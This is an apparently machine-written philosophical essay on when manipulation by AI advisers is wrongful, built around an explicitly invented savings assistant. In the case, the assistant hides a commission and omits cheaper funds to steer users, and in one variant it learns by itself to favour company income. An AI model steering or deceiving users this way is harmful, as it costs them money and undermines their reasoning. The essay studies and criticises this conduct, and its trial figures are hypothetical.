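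Gibert supports her view with cases where she thinks someone makes another person reason worse without wronging them. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping he will take foolish risks. A negotiator flatters her male counterpart. But Gibert thinks the negotiator would wrong him if she dug up sensitive information to make him too ashamed to bargain well. Her view can explain the difference, because he has a right to privacy but no right not to be flattered.

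Parmer doubts that the seemingly harmless cases are harmless. Sports penalise some attempts to unsettle opponents, and some writers on negotiation reject manipulative tactics altogether. Even if the tactics are permissible, the conventions of the activity could explain why, just as boxing permits knockouts even though knocking people out is wrong by default.

According to the encyclopedia, Gibert must also show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right, and that we have independent reason to believe in that right. In one test case, Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert replies that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc because Gibert offers no general theory of such rights. He thinks it would be very hard to find a theory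 that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

Massimo Renzo has criticised Gibert's view too. On his own account of manipulation, Molly wrongs Tom by using his ability to draw conclusions to serve her own ends. If so, we can explain the wrong without appealing to a separate right not to be misled.

Renzo's explanation seems closer to what Tom would complain about, but Gibert's view helps check a vague accusation because an investigator can ask which right the company infringed. If a company offers to compare products for people, a right to an honest comparison doesn't look ad hoc, since we would expect honesty from a human adviser too.

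### Counting one fault twice

If a customer complains that an assistant hid its commission, bypassed her reason and manipulated her, she may be describing a single wrong in three ways.

Whether secrecy counts as a separate fault depends on why it is wrong. Some of the explanations that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues collect imply that it does, for example that it breaks an implicit promise to be open. On another explanation, secrecy matters only because people scrutinise a hidden influence less. If that explanation is right, an investigator who has already counted the damage to the customer's reasoning shouldn't count secrecy as well.

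One way to test whether the secrecy counts by itself is to imagine that it had no effect. Suppose the customer would have thought just as hard and bought the same product if she had known about the commission. If she can still reasonably object that the company kept it from her, the secrecy counts by itself. It seems she can, if the company had led her to expect impartial advice.

Other reasons overlap in the same way. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention the view that reducing someone's agency is wrong because it ranks their interests below another party's. An investigator who accepts that view shouldn't count reducing a person's agency and favoring another party's interests as two faults when both refer to the same ranking.

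The word "manipulation" can also suggest a fault that isn't there. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) raises the puzzle that if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it is deceptive, something else must explain why other manipulation is wrong. So once an investigator has reported a deception, calling it manipulative as well adds nothing unless she can name a further feature, such as pressure.

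She can also make the opposite mistake of treating separate faults as one. A refund would make up for the money a customer lost and an apology for the broken promise, but neither would make up for both.

### An invented savings assistant

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company runs an assistant that offers to compare savings funds. One fund's manager pays the company a commission for every user who chooses that fund, so the company has told the assistant to promote it. Everything the assistant says about the fund is true, but the assistant leaves out cheaper alternatives. Users can choose any fund and switch later without charge.

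Researchers randomly assign 3,000 people to three equal groups. One group chooses without the assistant. The other two get the same advice from it, but only one of those groups learns about the commission.

| Group | People | Chose the fund |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Assistant, commission hidden | 1,000 | 320 (32%) |
| Assistant, commission disclosed | 1,000 | 230 (23%) |

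With its commission hidden, the assistant raised the share choosing the fund by 12 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, because the groups can't be perfectly alike. For two groups of *n* people in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ chose the fund, the usual 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. For the first two groups, the part after the ± sign is 0.038, or 3.8 points, so the interval runs from about 8 to 16 points. The same calculation gives the other rows.

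| Comparison | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commission against no assistant | 12 | 8 to 16 |
| Hidden commission against disclosed commission | 9 | 5 to 13 |
| Disclosed commission against no assistant | 3 | −1 to 7 |

Disclosure removed 9 of the 12 points, so most of the effect fails the disclosure test. The remaining 3 points might reflect no real effect, or one as large as about 7 points. The company therefore couldn't claim that disclosure had made its assistant harmless.

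Suppose the fund costs each extra chooser €40 a year more than what they would otherwise have picked. With the commission hidden, there are 120 extra choosers per 1,000 users, so the total loss is 120 × €40, or €4,800 a year. Because the size of the effect is uncertain, the loss could be from about €3,300 to €6,300. A loss of €4,800 averages only €4.80 per user, but the people who switched lose €40 each and most of the others lose nothing.

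### What the trial can't show

The trial doesn't show which users the assistant influenced. If the assistant put nobody off the fund, 200 of the 320 people who chose it would have done so anyway, so each of the 320 has a 3 in 8 chance of having chosen it because of the assistant. If the assistant did put some people off, it must have led more than 120 others to choose the fund. Anyone running a refund scheme would have to compensate everyone who chose the fund or find better evidence about each person.

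The trial also has no group with an unpaid assistant. An impartial assistant might have pointed out the cheaper funds and reduced the share choosing this one to 12%. The company's bias would then be responsible for a difference of 20 points. Researchers would also need to run this comparison to find out how the commission affected the advice.

The trial also can't show whether disclosure made people too suspicious. The 9-point drop could mean that people sensibly allowed for the adviser's bias, or that they stopped listening to it altogether. Their suspicion saved them money because this fund was expensive, but it could lead them to reject a good fund next time. Researchers could test this by having the assistant recommend a sponsored fund that is cheaper than people's alternatives, with and without disclosure. If disclosure led as many people to reject the cheaper fund as the expensive one,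 they would probably be reacting to the label rather than weighing the advice.

### Reaching a verdict

The table goes through the questions in order and gives a change that would answer each objection or fill a gap in the evidence.

| Question | Answer for the savings assistant | Useful change |
|---|---|---|
| What did it change? | It led about 120 more people in 1,000 to choose the fund. Nobody measured their beliefs | Test an unpaid assistant too, and ask people what they believe about fees |
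| Did it hide or misrepresent anything? | It hid the commission while offering a comparison | State the commission beside the recommendation |
| Did it work through people's reasoning? | Partly, since its facts were true, but it left out the cheaper funds | List comparable funds with their fees |
| Did it use pressure, remove options or lack consent? | It used no pressure and removed no options, but users had agreed to a comparison, not a paid promotion | Ask before showing paid recommendations |
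| Do people still govern their choices? | Largely, but they can't reconsider a bias they don't know about | Send a yearly fee comparison with a link for switching |
| Did it cause harm? | Yes, about €40 a year for each extra chooser | Promote a fund only if it costs the user no more |
| Whose interests and data did it use? | It put the company's income first. It used no personal data to target anyone | Rank funds without regard to commission |
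| Did anyone intend this, and who is responsible? | The company told it to promote the fund, so the company is responsible | Withdraw the instruction and check that the ranking changes |

Several of these answers describe the same fault. The company sold its influence over advice that it presented as a comparison, and the missing funds and the commission's place in the ranking are part of that. The secrecy makes the fault worse because it stops people from allowing for the bias. The €40 is a separate loss.

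The company might reply that it never said anything false. In a case discussed by Breakey (2023), Anna gives Bob accurate, relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes, but leaves out some facts because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey argues that she has still manipulated him, though by rational means. The savings company left out the cheaper funds because mentioning them would have informed people, so it has a weaker excuse than Anna.

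The company could also say that the commission pays for a free service that people find useful. That counts in its favour, but it supports having some source of income, not hiding the commission. The company could instead charge a small fee or take the same commission on every fund. Because these alternatives are acceptable, the benefit doesn't outweigh the objection, and the company should stop running the assistant in its present form. Each person's loss is probably too small for the EU's ban on manipulative AI to apply, but a practice can be wrong without meeting a legal threshold for significant harm.

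Changing the ranking is better than disclosure alone because it removes the bias. Disclosure would be an improvement, but it would leave users to correct biased advice themselves.

### If the fund is better for users

Suppose the fund is €40 a year cheaper than what the extra choosers would otherwise have picked, and everything else stays the same. The assistant now saves €4,800 a year per 1,000 users. Someone who objects only to harm would no longer object. By Tarsney's definition, the steering is no longer manipulative if fully informed users would endorse the fund, though the assistant may still deceive them about its impartiality.

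Disclosure now leads 90 people in 1,000 to miss the better fund, which costs them €3,600 a year in total. The company could therefore give the paternalistic justification that it hides the commission for its users' own good.

Greenspan describes this kind of manipulation, in which people would share the manipulator's goal if they saw the whole picture, but seeing it beforehand would put them off. Her example is a teacher who plays down the problems with her subject to interest beginners. Students may thank the teacher later, and some users might thank the company, but that doesn't settle whether the teacher or the company had the right to decide for them.

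Renzo would still object, as he does to other manipulation for people's own good. Gibert would have grounds to object if hiding the commission infringed users' right to an honest comparison. Sunstein's welfarist argument also applies, because the company knows the fund's fees but may not know that a user needs her savings in March.

Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could still justify some paternalistic manipulation. In the encyclopedia's example, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more career options. The teacher may briefly undermine the student's autonomy but increase it overall, which would make the manipulation wrong in one respect but justified on balance. It is hard to justify manipulating someone to save them €40 in the same way.

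The objection to the secrecy is weaker in this version, but it still holds. The company should first try telling people about both the commission and the saving, and showing them the calculation. If nearly as many people then choose the fund, the paternalistic argument for secrecy fails. If far fewer do, the argument has some force, but a company that profits from the secrecy shouldn't be the one to judge whether it is good for people.

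### If nobody intended the effect

Suppose the fund is expensive again, but nobody told the assistant to promote it. The company trained the assistant to increase total income, and it learned to recommend whatever paid the company most. Every 1,000 users still lose a total of €4,800 a year, and their advice still puts the company's income first.

The assistant's silence about cheaper funds is no longer deception on the traditional definition, because nobody meant to cause a false belief. Noggle's 1996 account stops applying for a similar reason. Klenk could still call the influence manipulative, because indifference doesn't require an intention. Gibert's view might not change either, since a company can carelessly infringe someone's right to an honest comparison.

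The company is less to blame at first, because it was careless rather than dishonest. As with the chatbot trained to increase renewals, the company becomes more to blame if its staff learn of the effect and keep the assistant because it makes money.

Because there was no instruction to withdraw, the developers need to take commission income out of the training score, retrain the assistant, and compare its recommendations with and without information about commissions.

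### If users asked to be steered

Finally, suppose a woman who has put off saving for years asks the assistant to choose a fund for her and nag her every week until she pays in. Her request removes the objection to the nagging, much as entering a boxing ring removes the objection to being punched. On Gibert's view, she has waived any right the nagging would have infringed. Klenk could still call the nagging manipulative, but he accepts that some manipulation is permissible.

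She asked for a push towards saving, and that doesn't permit a push towards whichever fund pays the company. Similarly, Parmer points out that letting someone into your house doesn't permit them to destroy your property. The objections to the hidden commission and the extra €40 therefore remain.

If she knew about the commission and the cheaper funds and still told the assistant to go ahead, those objections would mostly disappear too. She might reasonably think €40 a year is worth paying to stop putting off the decision. But her choice doesn't show what the other 999 users want.

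The company could make steering a setting that is off by default. Users who turned it on would choose the goal, such as the lowest fees, and how often the assistant reminds them. They should also be able to stop the reminders with one tap, because people who ask for reminders may later tire of them.
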